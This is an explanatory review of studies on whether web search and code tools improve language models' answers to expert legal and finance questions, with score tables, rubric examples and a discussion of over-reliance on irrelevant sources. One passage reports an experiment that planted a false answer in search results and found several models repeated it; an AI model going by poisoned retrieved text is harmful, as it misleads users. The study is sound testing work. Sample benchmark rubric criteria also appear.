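# Does web search help or hurt language models on expert reasoning tasks? Evidence from law and finance on over-reliance on external sources

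## What changes when a language model can search the web, and what counts as relying on it too much?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it continues a passage well. It answers a question one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from this training alone. It is limited to what the training text covers, and it is less detailed on obscure subjects, such as a county court's filing rules, than on widely covered ones, such as the French Revolution.

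Developers therefore give models tool access, meaning permission to call outside programs before answering. The important tools for legal and financial work are web search and a code interpreter, which runs code the model writes and returns the output. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) found that web search raised some models' scores on hard law and finance questions and lowered others', and attributed the losses mainly to over-reliance on external sources. Later tests with different designs found large gains.

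### One question, start to finish

An employment lawyer might have a client in California, an engineer who owned 3 percent of a start-up. A Texas company bought the start-up, she sold her whole stake, and the sale agreement barred her from working for a competitor for two years. Now a rival in Los Angeles has offered her a job, and she wants to know whether she can take it. California law voids most agreements not to compete, but it lets an owner who sells her share of a business promise the buyer that she will stay out of its market.

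Without tools, a language model answers from what it learned in training. With search, software called the harness gives the model its tools, passes on its calls and collects its answer. The model first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. It answers directly when the request draws on established facts or on material already in the conversation. The engineer's question fits both descriptions, because the basic rule is old and she supplied the facts that matter, but legislatures amend such statutes.

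Models differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Some of the difference comes from the search instructions each model is given. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions, it searched on 478 prompts instead of its usual 634. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat with the same instructions.

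When a model searches the web, it has to write a short query. In real conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, nearly 80 percent of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The engineer's story might become "California non-compete sale of business exception shareholder," which leaves out her 3 percent and the Texas buyer. The results will address the general question in the query, and someone still has to apply them to her situation.

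A tool return is the text or number that a tool gives back. For a search, the return contains titles, web addresses, and excerpts or longer page text. OpenAI lists separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding something within a page. The engineer's query could bring up the statute, two law-firm blog posts, a news story about recent amendments and a forum thread. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT gathered about 43 addresses per prompt that led to searching, and DeepSeek gathered about 14.

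Then the model decides whether to search again. Microsoft offers developers a fast mode, which sends the user's question straight to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, and an "agentic" mode, in which the model analyzes the results and decides whether to keep searching. Anthropic estimates that a single-fact query takes one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. Later queries are more specific about dates, places and names, as Amani and colleagues found, and they increasingly borrow terms from earlier results. People narrow searches this way too, but it means a misleading early page can misdirect later searches.

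By the time the model writes its answer, its prompt has grown to include the search queries and results as well as the engineer's question and the harness's instructions. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, all search results enter the context window, the text a model can draw on at once, and Anthropic warns that much of their content can be irrelevant. In a sample exchange in the documentation about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, the model searches once and the input comes to 6,039 tokens (word fragments). In newer versions, the model can write code to filter the results before they reach the context window.

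Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a simpler arrangement in which software puts retrieved text in the model's prompt before the model answers. In its simplest form, the software retrieves the text without any decision by the model, much as in Microsoft's fast mode. As in a search loop, the model then writes its answer from a prompt full of other people's text. Experiments on RAG are therefore relevant to web search too, though they don't show when a model chooses to search.

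A code interpreter works the same way, except that the model sends a calculation instead of a query. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes the steps. The model first judges whether running code would help, which is usually true for long or precision-sensitive math but not for simple sums. It then writes a program, which runs in an isolated container with no internet access and returns the printed output or an error message. Suppose a client asks for the monthly payment on a $400,000 loan at 6 percent over thirty years. The program evaluates 400,000 × 0.005 / (1 − 1.005^−360) and returns $2,398.20. The arithmetic is dependable, but the model chooses the formula and can choose the wrong one. If the contract makes the first five years interest-only, the payment in those years is $2,000, but the same program will still return $2,398.20.

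### Lookup, research and reasoning

How much search can help depends on the question. Some questions are lookups, such as "On what date did California's most recent amendment to its non-compete law take effect?" Some page states the answer, and the model only has to find it and copy it correctly. Other questions require research, such as "Has a California appeals court ruled on a seller with a very small stake?" The model has to find the controlling case, meaning the decision that binds the court in question, and check that no later decision has overturned it. This can be hard, and a model without search may well invent a case, but if the case exists, it is recorded in a document.

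The engineer's question requires expert reasoning because the answer depends on her facts, which no web page contains. A lawyer or a model may already know the rule, but either would still have to choose between the general ban and the exception for sellers, decide whether Texas law applies, apply the exception to a 3 percent owner, weigh the arguments that such a small stake should not count, and explain all this to someone who has to accept or refuse a job.

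Akyürek and colleagues asked their experts for questions of this sort, which require "substantial analysis, interpretation, or creative thinking," and designed them to be solvable by reasoning alone. They add that models often still benefit from looking up cases or running computations. In practice, lookup and reasoning overlap. A careful lawyer with the engineer's file would reason about it and also check the cases. In finance, finding a company's third-quarter revenue is a lookup, while advising the company on whether to refinance its debt takes several lookups, a calculation, and then a judgment that the lookups and calculation don't settle.

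The two kinds of question are also graded differently. An evaluator can check a revenue figure against an answer key, but an answer to the engineer's question is usually graded with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria written by experts. One criterion might award points for identifying the sale-of-business exception, and another might deduct points for discussing an irrelevant statute. Because experts are expensive, a language model, called an LLM judge, commonly decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests, cautions that these judges can give different verdicts on different runs and need calibrating against human experts. It also notes that a score measures the model and the harness together, which matters whenever two search-equipped models are compared.

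Researchers measure what a tool contributes by having the same model answer the same questions with and without it. Amani and colleagues did this using everyday prompts for which each model had chosen to search, and a judge scored the answers' factuality on a scale up to 5. With search, GPT-5.3-chat rose from 2.81 to 3.50, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 slipped from 3.41 to 3.29, although its answers became more complete. The judge came within one point of human raters only 67 to 77 percent of the time, so the large gain is easier to trust than the small loss.

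### What the word over-reliance covers

A model over-relies on outside material when using it makes an answer worse than the model could have given without it. Copying from a source is not a fault in itself. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools exist to supply what a model does not know, so a model that repeats a false search result about an unfamiliar subject may have had no better information. The term "over-reliance" has nonetheless been used for several different things.

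A model can repeat false information from search results even when it answers correctly without them. Yang and colleagues asked 14 models which animal first orbited the Earth, and without a search tool all of them correctly named the dog Laika. Several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after the researchers planted that name in the search results.

A model can also search unnecessarily. Anthropic gives "Who founded Apple?" as an example of a question that Claude should answer from existing knowledge. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) calls this over-searching and links it to wasted computation and to false statements, which arise when irrelevant text enters the prompt. Training a model to search less is difficult because it can also fail to search when it needs to, such as when a user asks for today's weather. Anthropic reports that balancing the two took many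 rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

Finally, a model can summarize sources instead of making an argument. The engineer asks whether she may accept the job and receives a summary of five law-firm articles on non-compete clauses that doesn't say whether the exception applies to her. Akyürek and colleagues criticized models for this, describing them as relying on external sources "rather than providing a cohesive answer to the question." The search may have been sensible and the summary may be accurate, so a grader who checks only facts and citations could find nothing to correct. The grader would notice the fault only by asking whether the answer applied the law to a 3 percent owner.

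### Why extra text need not be harmless

There is a serious argument that access to search should not make a model's answers worse. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

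Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the clause is void. Taking the job is worth 10 to her if the clause is void and −20 if it is enforceable, and staying put is worth 0. If she decides now, taking the job has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so she takes it. If a free search would settle the point for certain, she will take the job only when the clause is void, and her expected value before searching is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If the search returns only irrelevant pages, her estimate stays at 70 percent and she takes the job with the same expected value of 1.

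The general proof works the same way. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected value when the evidence is k. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each outcome, so its expected value is Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). An agent who does not look must pick one act for all outcomes, so its expected value is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). The first is never smaller than the second, because the agent who looks can still choose the same act for every outcome. The theorem therefore depends on the agent being able to ignore the evidence.

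It also depends on conditions. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, states the main ones: the evidence costs nothing, and the agent is certain to respond to it rationally. Ye mentions that too much evidence may cloud a person's judgment, and also reviews stranger exceptions. In one, a clock hand points in one of four directions, and a glance from a distance shows only that it points in the true direction or one of the two beside it. The viewer may bet on an odd or an even position, winning 40 cents or losing 60. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2, so even looks twice as likely as odd, and the viewer bets on even and loses. Acting on the glance loses money at every position, even though what it shows is true, because the viewer cannot tell exactly what it has shown.

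A language model fails the rationality condition because it generates each part of its answer from the whole prompt, including irrelevant pages. Even if it writes that a page is irrelevant, that page may still affect the answer.

The size of the effect can be measured without a search tool. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but was not needed. The passages had a median length of 37 words and did not change the correct answer, but they cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason at length before answering lost as much accuracy as those that do not. Asking for a full explanation generally raised accuracy but did not narrow the gap between problems with and without the passage. However, there is more reason to presume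 that a passage in an exam question is relevant than that a search result is, because examiners are expected to include material for a reason.

Search results can also mislead a model because they tend to be on topic even when they don't help answer the question. A query about a non-compete clause, for example, returns pages about non-compete clauses, but most of them concern other people's contracts. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant text from the same field as the question disturbed models' accuracy and confidence more than text from an entirely different field.

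*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with random documents, unrelated chats and deliberately misleading passages added to their prompts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 percent to 72.0 percent, while the open model gpt-oss-120b lost only about three points. Tools such as retrievers and calculators helped reasoning models when the prompts were clean, but with noisy prompts the tool-using systems did worse than the same models alone, partly because they called their tools repeatedly based on the contaminated text. The noise in these tests was planted, and a decent search engine will usually return something more useful than a random document, so the size of the losses does not apply directly to ordinary web search.

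## What happened when models got search and code tools on hard law and finance questions?

In 2025, Akyürek and colleagues tested five leading models on 300 difficult finance questions and 250 difficult legal ones, once with web search and once without. With search, five of the ten scores rose and five fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's finance score fell the most, from 0.266 to 0.207, where 1 is a perfect score. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning's law score rose the most, from 0.325 to 0.374. About half of the changes are small enough to be chance, and some of the researchers' statements about the results do not match their tables.

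### The questions and their rubrics

PRBench, short for Professional Reasoning Bench, has 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks. The data company Scale AI released it in November 2025, and Akyürek and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks had law degrees or, for finance, a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. They drew on questions they had asked chat assistants and questions their clients ask. The tasks cover 114 countries and dependencies and 47 US states and territories, so some depend on rules that a model is unlikely to know well from training.

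About 30 percent of the tasks are conversations with up to ten turns. In those, an open model such as DeepSeek R1 wrote the earlier replies, and the model being tested writes only the last one.

One sample task comes from a New Hampshire defense lawyer. A police officer searched her client's house without a warrant, and the client recorded him on a smartphone. The officer arrested the client in his own driveway. The client now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer wants the best strategy for defeating the charge before trial.

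The rubric awards 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision, and 8 for recognizing that under *State v. Mueller* the crime requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping statute. A model could find both cases by searching. To earn other points, it would have to apply the law, for instance by arguing that the officer could not reasonably believe that nobody would record him in a place open to public view. An answer loses points for mentioning *State v. Gerring* and for raising stock pretrial defenses such as the right to a speedy trial. A search could easily turn up that material too.

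In a sample finance task, the user asks how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without a forced sale of assets. The ratio compares the bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. The user then asks which early warnings the bank should set and what steps it should take. The rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points. The formula for the ratio, which any search would find, is worth 10. Many of the other points are for working out a plan, including 9 for setting the warnings by reasoning backward from the point of failure, 7 for assigning each step to a team, and 5 for stating how quickly each step would change the ratio.

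Akyürek and colleagues intended all the questions to be solvable by reasoning alone, but this is only roughly true. To meet the *Glik* criterion, a model without search has to remember the case, because it can't work out the name by reasoning.

The full benchmark has 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 per task, with weights from −10 to +10. A second expert reviewed each task, and independent experts later judged 93.9 percent of the criteria to be sound. The expert who writes a rubric decides in advance what earns credit, which matters for search because a model gets no credit for finding a relevant decision that the expert did not list.

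### How the scoring works

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, including any penalties, divided by the sum of the positive weights. In symbols, the score on task j is

sⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ Iⱼᵢ ÷ Σᵢ max(wⱼᵢ, 0)

where wⱼᵢ is the weight of criterion i and Iⱼᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not.

An invented rubric for the California engineer's non-compete question might award 10 points for identifying the sale-of-business exception, 8 for applying it to a 3 percent owner, 6 for deciding whether Texas law governs, and 4 for suggesting she ask the buyer for a waiver. It might also deduct 5 for discussing an irrelevant statute. The positive weights total 28, so an answer that earns the 10, the 8 and the 4 scores 22/28, or 0.79.

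Suppose the model searches and then writes an answer that explains the exception and suggests the waiver. The answer misses 8 points because it never applies the exception to her small stake, and it loses 5 more for a paragraph on an irrelevant statute that the model found on a law firm's blog. It scores (10 + 4 − 5)/28, or 0.32, even though everything it states about the law may be true.

A model's overall score is the average over all n tasks, with a floor of zero: S = max(0, (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ). A single answer can score below zero and pull the average down. For example, an answer to the engineer that met no positive criterion and discussed the irrelevant statute would score −5/28, or −0.18. The overall score combines missed points and penalties, and Akyürek and colleagues did not break the changes down, so a drop with search could come from either or both.

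The LLM judge was OpenAI's o4-mini. To check it, the researchers had two experts and several candidate judges grade answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.603 between o4-mini and the experts, and was 0.589 between the two experts. GPT-4.1 did about as well, at 0.605, but o4-mini was cheaper. Scale AI reports that o4-mini agreed with the experts 80.2 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79.6 percent of the time.

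The judge therefore disagrees with an expert on about one verdict in five, about as often as a second expert would. Each overall score in the search test rests on roughly 5,000 verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent bias would remain. For example, if o4-mini were more likely to accept a point that came with a citation, search would look more useful than it is. The graded answers came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers published no separate agreement figure for answers written with search. A preference for the style of other OpenAI models matters less, because the test compares each model's scores with search on and off.

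### Scores with search on and off

The table gives the average scores that Akyürek and colleagues published, with the change worked out for each model.

| Model | Finance, off | Finance, on | Change | Law, off | Law, on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.266 | 0.207 | −0.059 | 0.297 | 0.255 | −0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.323 | 0.290 | −0.033 | 0.294 | 0.281 | −0.013 |
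| GPT-5 | 0.394 | 0.382 | −0.012 | 0.377 | 0.383 | +0.006 |
| o3 | 0.336 | 0.347 | +0.011 | 0.352 | 0.398 | +0.046 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.333 | +0.019 | 0.325 | 0.374 | +0.049 |

Averaged over the five models, search lowered the finance score by 0.015 and raised the legal score by 0.009. These averages are close to zero only because large gains and losses cancel out. Gemini lost more than a fifth of its finance score, while Grok's legal score rose by 15 percent and o3's by 13 percent. Search also widened the differences between models. In law, the gap between the best and worst grew from 0.083 to 0.143.

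Search helped more, or hurt less, in law than in finance for all five models. Two models lost in both fields but lost less in law, two gained in both but gained more in law, and GPT-5 had a small loss in finance and a small gain in law. This pattern is suggestive but not firm, because all five models would differ in the same direction about one time in sixteen if the field made no difference. One possible reason is that the sample legal rubric gives substantial credit for naming particular cases, while the finance one gives most of its credit for constructing a plan, but two samples out of 1,100 cannot establish this.

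### Adding a code interpreter

Akyürek and colleagues then gave three of the models a code interpreter as well as search.

| Model and field | No tools | Search | Search and code | Added by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, finance | 0.336 | 0.347 | 0.342 | −0.005 |
| GPT-5, finance | 0.394 | 0.382 | 0.381 | −0.001 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, finance | 0.314 | 0.333 | 0.325 | −0.008 |
| o3, law | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.400 | +0.002 |
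| GPT-5, law | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.000 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, law | 0.325 | 0.374 | 0.377 | +0.003 |

Adding code to search made almost no difference. In finance, where code should be more useful, all three scores were slightly lower with both tools than with search alone. This may be because few points depend on arithmetic that a model could get wrong, as in the liquidity task.

No model had the code interpreter without search, so the results cannot show whether code helps a model that is otherwise working from memory. If search did some harm in finance, that harm could have masked a benefit from code. Gemini and Claude, the two models that search hurt most, were not in this test.

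### What the researchers wrote about the results

Akyürek and colleagues write in their appendix that search was generally useful for Grok and o3 and hurt the other models. That is accurate for finance. But in law, GPT-5's score rose by 0.006, which is too little to count as a benefit but is not a loss.

The paper contradicts itself about the code interpreter. According to the main text, the interpreter added nothing beyond what search had provided, but the appendix makes an exception for Grok in finance. The main text is right, because Grok scored 0.325 in finance with both tools and 0.333 with search alone. Grok did score higher with both tools than with none, but search accounts for that gain.

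The main text also describes o3 as the leader once the models have tools. That was true in law, but in finance GPT-5 was ahead by 0.035 with search and by 0.039 with both search and code.

Scale AI wrote in the blog post announcing the benchmark that search "did not ultimately raise the top-tier scores." This is correct for finance, where the best score in the table is GPT-5's 0.394 without search, but not for law. With search, o3 moved from behind GPT-5 to ahead of it and scored 0.398, the highest legal score up to that point. The best legal scores without tools were GPT-5's 0.377 in the search table and GPT-5 Pro's 0.37 among the 20 models in Scale AI's main evaluation. Someone who read the blog post alone would think that search helps only weaker models catch up.

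Akyürek and colleagues blame the losses on over-reliance on external sources, and Scale AI's post adds that models went wrong while piecing together irrelevant content. The researchers may well be right, but they published no count of how many answers failed this way.

Switching on search may also have changed the prompt, because harnesses usually add instructions when they offer a model a search tool. Prompts can have a large effect on these scores. Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, ran three newer Gemini models on the 300 finance questions without search. The models scored between 0.236 and 0.271 with prompts borrowed from earlier research, and between 0.292 and 0.327 with a simpler request to reason step by step. The improvements ranged from 0.046 to 0.066, about as much as search raised or lowered any score.

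Time limits are another possible cause. In their main evaluation, Akyürek and colleagues allowed each model 60 minutes and up to five attempts at an answer, and reduced the reasoning effort from high to low on the last attempt. If the same limits applied in the search test, some answers written with search may have had less reasoning behind them because searching takes time, and over-reliance would not be the reason they were worse. The researchers do not report how often a model reached its last attempt.

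### How much could be chance?

Akyürek and colleagues ran their main evaluation three times but the tool test only once, and they gave no margins of error for it. A rough margin can be worked out from an assumption about how much the effect of search varies between questions. On one task search might add 0.3 to a model's score, and on the next it might subtract 0.2. Suppose that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. This figure is an assumption, not something the researchers published. The 95 percent margin for the average change is then

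1.96 × 0.25 ÷ √300 = 0.028

for the 300 finance questions and 0.031 for the 250 legal ones, or about 0.03 in both fields.

Five of the ten changes are larger than that margin: Gemini's losses in both fields, Claude's loss in finance, and the gains by o3 and Grok in law. GPT-5's two changes, Claude's small loss in law, and the small gains by o3 and Grok in finance are all well inside the margin, so it is reasonable to treat those five as too close to call.

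The number of differences that exceed the margins depends on the assumed standard deviation. If it is 0.35, the margins grow to 0.040 and 0.043, and only Gemini's finance loss and the legal gains by o3 and Grok exceed them. The same three also exceed the margins if we keep the original assumption but widen the margins to account for ten comparisons, any of which might look large by chance. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that search helped some models and hurt at least one, but weaker that it hurt Claude.

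This margin indicates whether the result would hold for other hard questions of the same kind. The same models might also score differently if they answered the same questions again. The leaderboard page for Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* gives some evidence on this, with intervals for the full set of 500 legal tasks without tools. On a scale of 100, o3 scored 48.57 ± 0.54, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.84 ± 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.43 ± 0.20.

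Those intervals are narrow because they come from three runs on 500 questions. Intervals for the difference between two single runs on 250 questions should be about three and a half times as wide, or between 0.007 and 0.019 on the search table's scale. Answers written with search probably vary more than this, since a model can send different queries and read different pages each time.

A second check points to similar variation. Scale AI's leaderboard also gives scores without tools on the same hard questions, rounded to two decimals, and these should match the "off" columns in the search table. Four pairs of scores can be compared. They match for GPT-5 in finance (0.39 on the leaderboard, 0.394 in the table) and o3 in law (0.35 and 0.352). They differ by between 0.01 and 0.02 for o3 in finance (0.35 and 0.336) and GPT-5 in law (0.36 and 0.377).

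That is enough to change the smaller results. In finance, o3's gain from search disappears when measured against the leaderboard's 0.35, because o3 scored 0.347 with search. In law, GPT-5's gain grows from 0.006 to about 0.02 when measured against 0.36. The larger effects remain, and search added between 0.04 and 0.05 to o3's law score whichever baseline is used.

### Why the choice of questions may favor search

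The tool test used 550 questions, the harder half of the benchmark. Akyürek and colleagues averaged the scores of all 20 models on each task and put the 300 lowest-scoring finance tasks and 250 lowest-scoring legal tasks into the Hard subset. The models had no tools in those runs, so the tool test used questions selected because models did badly on them without tools.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a model would average 0.40 on a task over many attempts but scored 0.30 in the run that the researchers used for sorting. The low score would make the task more likely to be put in the Hard subset. When the model tried again with search, it would tend to score about 0.40 even if search contributed nothing, so search would appear to raise the score by 0.10. This effect is probably small here, because each model's score is only a twentieth of the average that decides whether a task is hard.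 It would disappear if the researchers reran the "off" condition, and the mismatches with the leaderboard suggest they may have.

The more important effect of sorting by difficulty is that it removes tasks that models already answer well from memory, where search has little to add and can still make answers worse. It keeps tasks on which most models were missing something. Sometimes that is a fact search can supply, such as the name of a New Hampshire case. Search might therefore have looked worse on all 1,100 tasks than it did on these 550. But a question can also be hard because it calls for a difficult judgment, and search is not much use for that. Akyürek and colleagues did not run the tools on the easier half, so the size of the bias is unknown.

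If there is such a bias, it is more striking that Gemini and Claude did worse with search, because the selection of questions should have favored it. o3's and Grok's gains in law may then also overstate how much search would help a lawyer with an ordinary question.

### Newer models

The five models in the search test are now well behind the leaders. Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking site, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as the top scorer on the full legal set, with 61.56. GPT-5 scored 48.96. Muse Spark 1.3 also leads in finance with 59.54, while the best score in November 2025 was 51. But newer models do not always score higher on this benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a legal score of 43.08, almost six points below GPT-5.

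The leaderboard has one score per model and no separate column for search. Akyürek and colleagues released evaluation code with instructions for sampling and grading answers, but the instructions describe no option for turning on search, so anyone repeating the comparison with and without search has to build that part. An outside version of the benchmark, packaged for the OpenReward platform, gives the model only a tool for submitting its answer. That version also replaces o4-mini with a different judge and counts the hard questions twice, for a total of 1,650 tasks, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones.

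The ten comparisons from 2025 appear to be the only published test of search on PRBench. The closest thing to an update is by Kankariya and Arık at Google Cloud, who had four differently organized agents answer each question and then merged the answers into one response. On the hard finance questions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.271 to 0.393 without search, a larger improvement than search gave any of the 2025 models.

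Kankariya and Arık did give their agents Google Search for a different test, Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short answers. The simplest of the four agents, which only reasons step by step, improved from 40.72 percent correct to 55.40 percent, and the other three gained between 8 and 10 points. Search can clearly help a 2026 model a lot when a question has a single correct answer. These results don't show whether it would help the same model write a better plan for a bank's treasurer.

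## When does search improve legal work?

Search helps a lot when a legal task is to find and cite the statutes and court decisions that settle a question. On 413 questions of this kind, thirteen models released in 2026 gave fully correct answers 27 percent of the time on average with research tools and 5 percent without them, and every model did better with tools. But on PRBench, search lowered the legal scores of two of five models. The newer models may explain some of the difference, but the two tests also reward different things.

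### A test that requires authorities

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues built the larger test at Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, and describe it in *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, all on U.S. law, spending about four hours on each. They made up new fact patterns so that a model could not answer by remembering a published problem, and they kept only questions whose answers attorneys could agree on.

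In one sample question, a Virginia trucking company needs two refrigerated trailers. It negotiates the specifications with a manufacturer, then has a finance company buy the trailers and lease them to it. Four months after delivery, both compressors fail, and the manufacturer soon goes bankrupt and stops honoring its warranty. The lease makes the monthly payments unconditional. Can the trucking company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the defects? The answer depends on a particular part of the commercial code and on cases that interpret it, though nobody can look up the answer itself.

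Each model could search the web and court opinions in the free database CourtListener, open pages, and save documents to query later. It had up to three hours per question, though 95 percent of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

The rubrics have 9.4 criteria on average, worth one to three points each, and include the authorities that a correct answer must cite. The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of answers that meet every criterion in their rubric. An answer also fails outright if it cites a web address that is invalid or does not lead to the authority claimed. A second score, the weighted pass, gives partial credit for the share of rubric points an answer earns.

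GPT-5.4 did the grading. It agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4 percent of 341 criteria, slightly above the attorneys' own agreement rate of 83.4 percent.

### Scores with and without tools

Drozdov and colleagues ran every model a second time without tools. The scores are percentages, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Model | All-pass, no tools | All-pass, tools | Change | Weighted pass, no tools | Weighted pass, tools | Change |
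|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7 | 42.9 | +34.2 | 63.0 | 85.4 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 40.0 | +33.2 | 57.9 | 83.4 | +25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 38.5 | +31.2 | 58.0 | 85.6 | +27.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 31.2 | +27.8 | 50.3 | 82.7 | +32.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | 30.8 | +24.5 | 60.8 | 83.2 | +22.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.9 | 29.8 | +26.9 | 48.4 | 80.1 | +31.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.1 | 27.6 | +24.5 | 46.7 | 76.8 | +30.1 |
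| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 | 25.2 | +22.5 | 53.0 | 78.4 | +25.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.1 | 23.2 | +19.1 | 52.0 | 80.9 | +28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5 | 20.8 | +14.3 | 60.8 | 75.4 | +14.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9 | 15.5 | +12.6 | 48.4 | 75.3 | +26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.3 | +11.2 | 49.6 | 68.8 | +19.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2 | 12.6 | +10.4 | 42.6 | 68.0 | +25.4 |

Removing the tools cut the all-pass rate by 22.5 points on average and the weighted pass by 25.6. The weakest model with tools, GPT-5.4-mini, beat the strongest model without them.

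Drozdov and colleagues note that the best models lost the most and conclude that these models' lead comes from finding and reading authorities rather than from remembered law. The all-pass column fits that conclusion, but the weighted column does not. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 22.4 points of weighted pass, less than average, while GLM-5.2 lost 32.4.

The two scores give different results because an all-pass rate magnifies improvements near the top of the scale. Suppose an answer has to meet nine criteria and has the same independent chance of meeting each. If that chance rises from 63 to 85 percent, the all-pass rate goes from under 2 percent to about 23 percent. A rise from 50 to 83 percent is larger, but it brings the all-pass rate to only about 19 percent. Opus's large loss is therefore weak evidence of how much law it remembers. Opus also had the highest weighted score without tools.

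Lawyers may also find an incomplete answer useful. Toulme (2026), in *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, reports that the legal AI company Harvey put the point at which answers stop helping a legal professional at about 60 percent of the required criteria. Above that, a slightly wrong analysis that cites the main cases still gives a lawyer a head start. Harvey sells legal AI products and used different rubrics, so the figure is only a rough guide to Legal Research Bench. Still, ten of the thirteen models scored below 60 percent of the rubric points without tools, and all thirteen scored above it with them.

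### What else changed when the tools went

The models without tools also had to produce the whole answer in one response, while models with tools could work for dozens of turns and go back to fill gaps in their arguments. The 22.5 points therefore reflect both search and the chance to work in steps.

Working in steps can help even without search, as Kankariya and Arık found with agents on PRBench. To separate the effect of working in steps from that of search, Drozdov and colleagues would have needed a third condition in which a model could draft, check and revise without a time limit but could not look anything up. More time would not help a model name a case it has never learned, so search probably accounts for most of the gain, but the exact share cannot be determined from this experiment.

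The grading also favors search. A complete answer has to cite the right authorities and provide working links, and a model without tools has to remember both. The attorneys listed an average of 6.2 authorities per question. A model could describe the trucking company's legal position correctly and still score zero because of one bad web address. Drozdov and colleagues do not report how many no-tool answers failed only for that reason. Bad links can't be the whole explanation, because the weighted pass excludes the source check and still fell by 25.6 points, but its criteria also give credit for naming authorities.

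Such a rubric makes sense because a lawyer can't file a brief that says only that the law is on her client's side, and an uncited conclusion leaves all the checking to her. The experiment is strong evidence that search helps models produce research a lawyer can use, but weaker evidence that it helps them reason about the law.

Unlike PRBench, Legal Research Bench does not penalize irrelevant material. Search can therefore lower a model's score by leading it to the wrong conclusion, but not by filling its answer with summaries that make the right conclusion hard to find.

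Search adds much less when the prompt already contains the material. Most tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, ask a model to analyze text in the prompt, such as a contract clause. On Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51 percent in October 2026, taking about 12 seconds per answer. The same model scored 55.29 percent on Legal Research Bench, where it had every tool and took nearly an hour per question. The gap does not measure difficulty alone, because LegalBench does not require a complete, cited research answer, but it suggests that current models handle legal text well once they have the right text.

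### More searching did not mean better answers

Of the thirteen models, those that worked longest were not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first and took the fewest turns, averaging 11.7 turns and 28.7 tool calls per question. Kimi K2.6 averaged almost 100 turns and 112 calls but was fully correct on 15.5 percent of questions. GPT-5.5 cost $7.34 per question and finished behind Opus, which cost $2.97. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show whether any one model would improve if it searched more.

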